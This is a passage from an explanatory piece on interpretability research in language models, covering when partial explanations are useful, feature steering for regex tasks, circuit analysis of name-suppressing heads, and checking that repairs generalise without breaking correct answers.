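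On this view, a partial explanation is worthwhile if it helps someone solve a problem. Lee and colleagues, who want stricter standards, describe a case in which researchers improved a model's performance on programming problems that required regular expressions (patterns for searching text) by strengthening related internal features. The researchers didn't need to predict the model's accuracy on every new prompt.

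An incomplete explanation can also help researchers find a better one. The manual circuit missed most of the model's errors, but in building it, earlier researchers had identified the heads that suppress the repeated name. Zhang and colleagues therefore knew where to look for the cause of the errors and could trace the effect of the bone.

The pragmatic approach keeps at least some of the six tests. Google DeepMind recommends trying simple methods such as prompting and probing first, and designing new ones only when those fail, which is close to the third test. A repair also needs to work on prompts that weren't used to design it. Lee and colleagues warn that the same intervention often has different effects on similar inputs and can change other behaviours too. Someone who strengthens a feature to correct one kind of mistake should therefore check how many right answers the change makes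 wrong.
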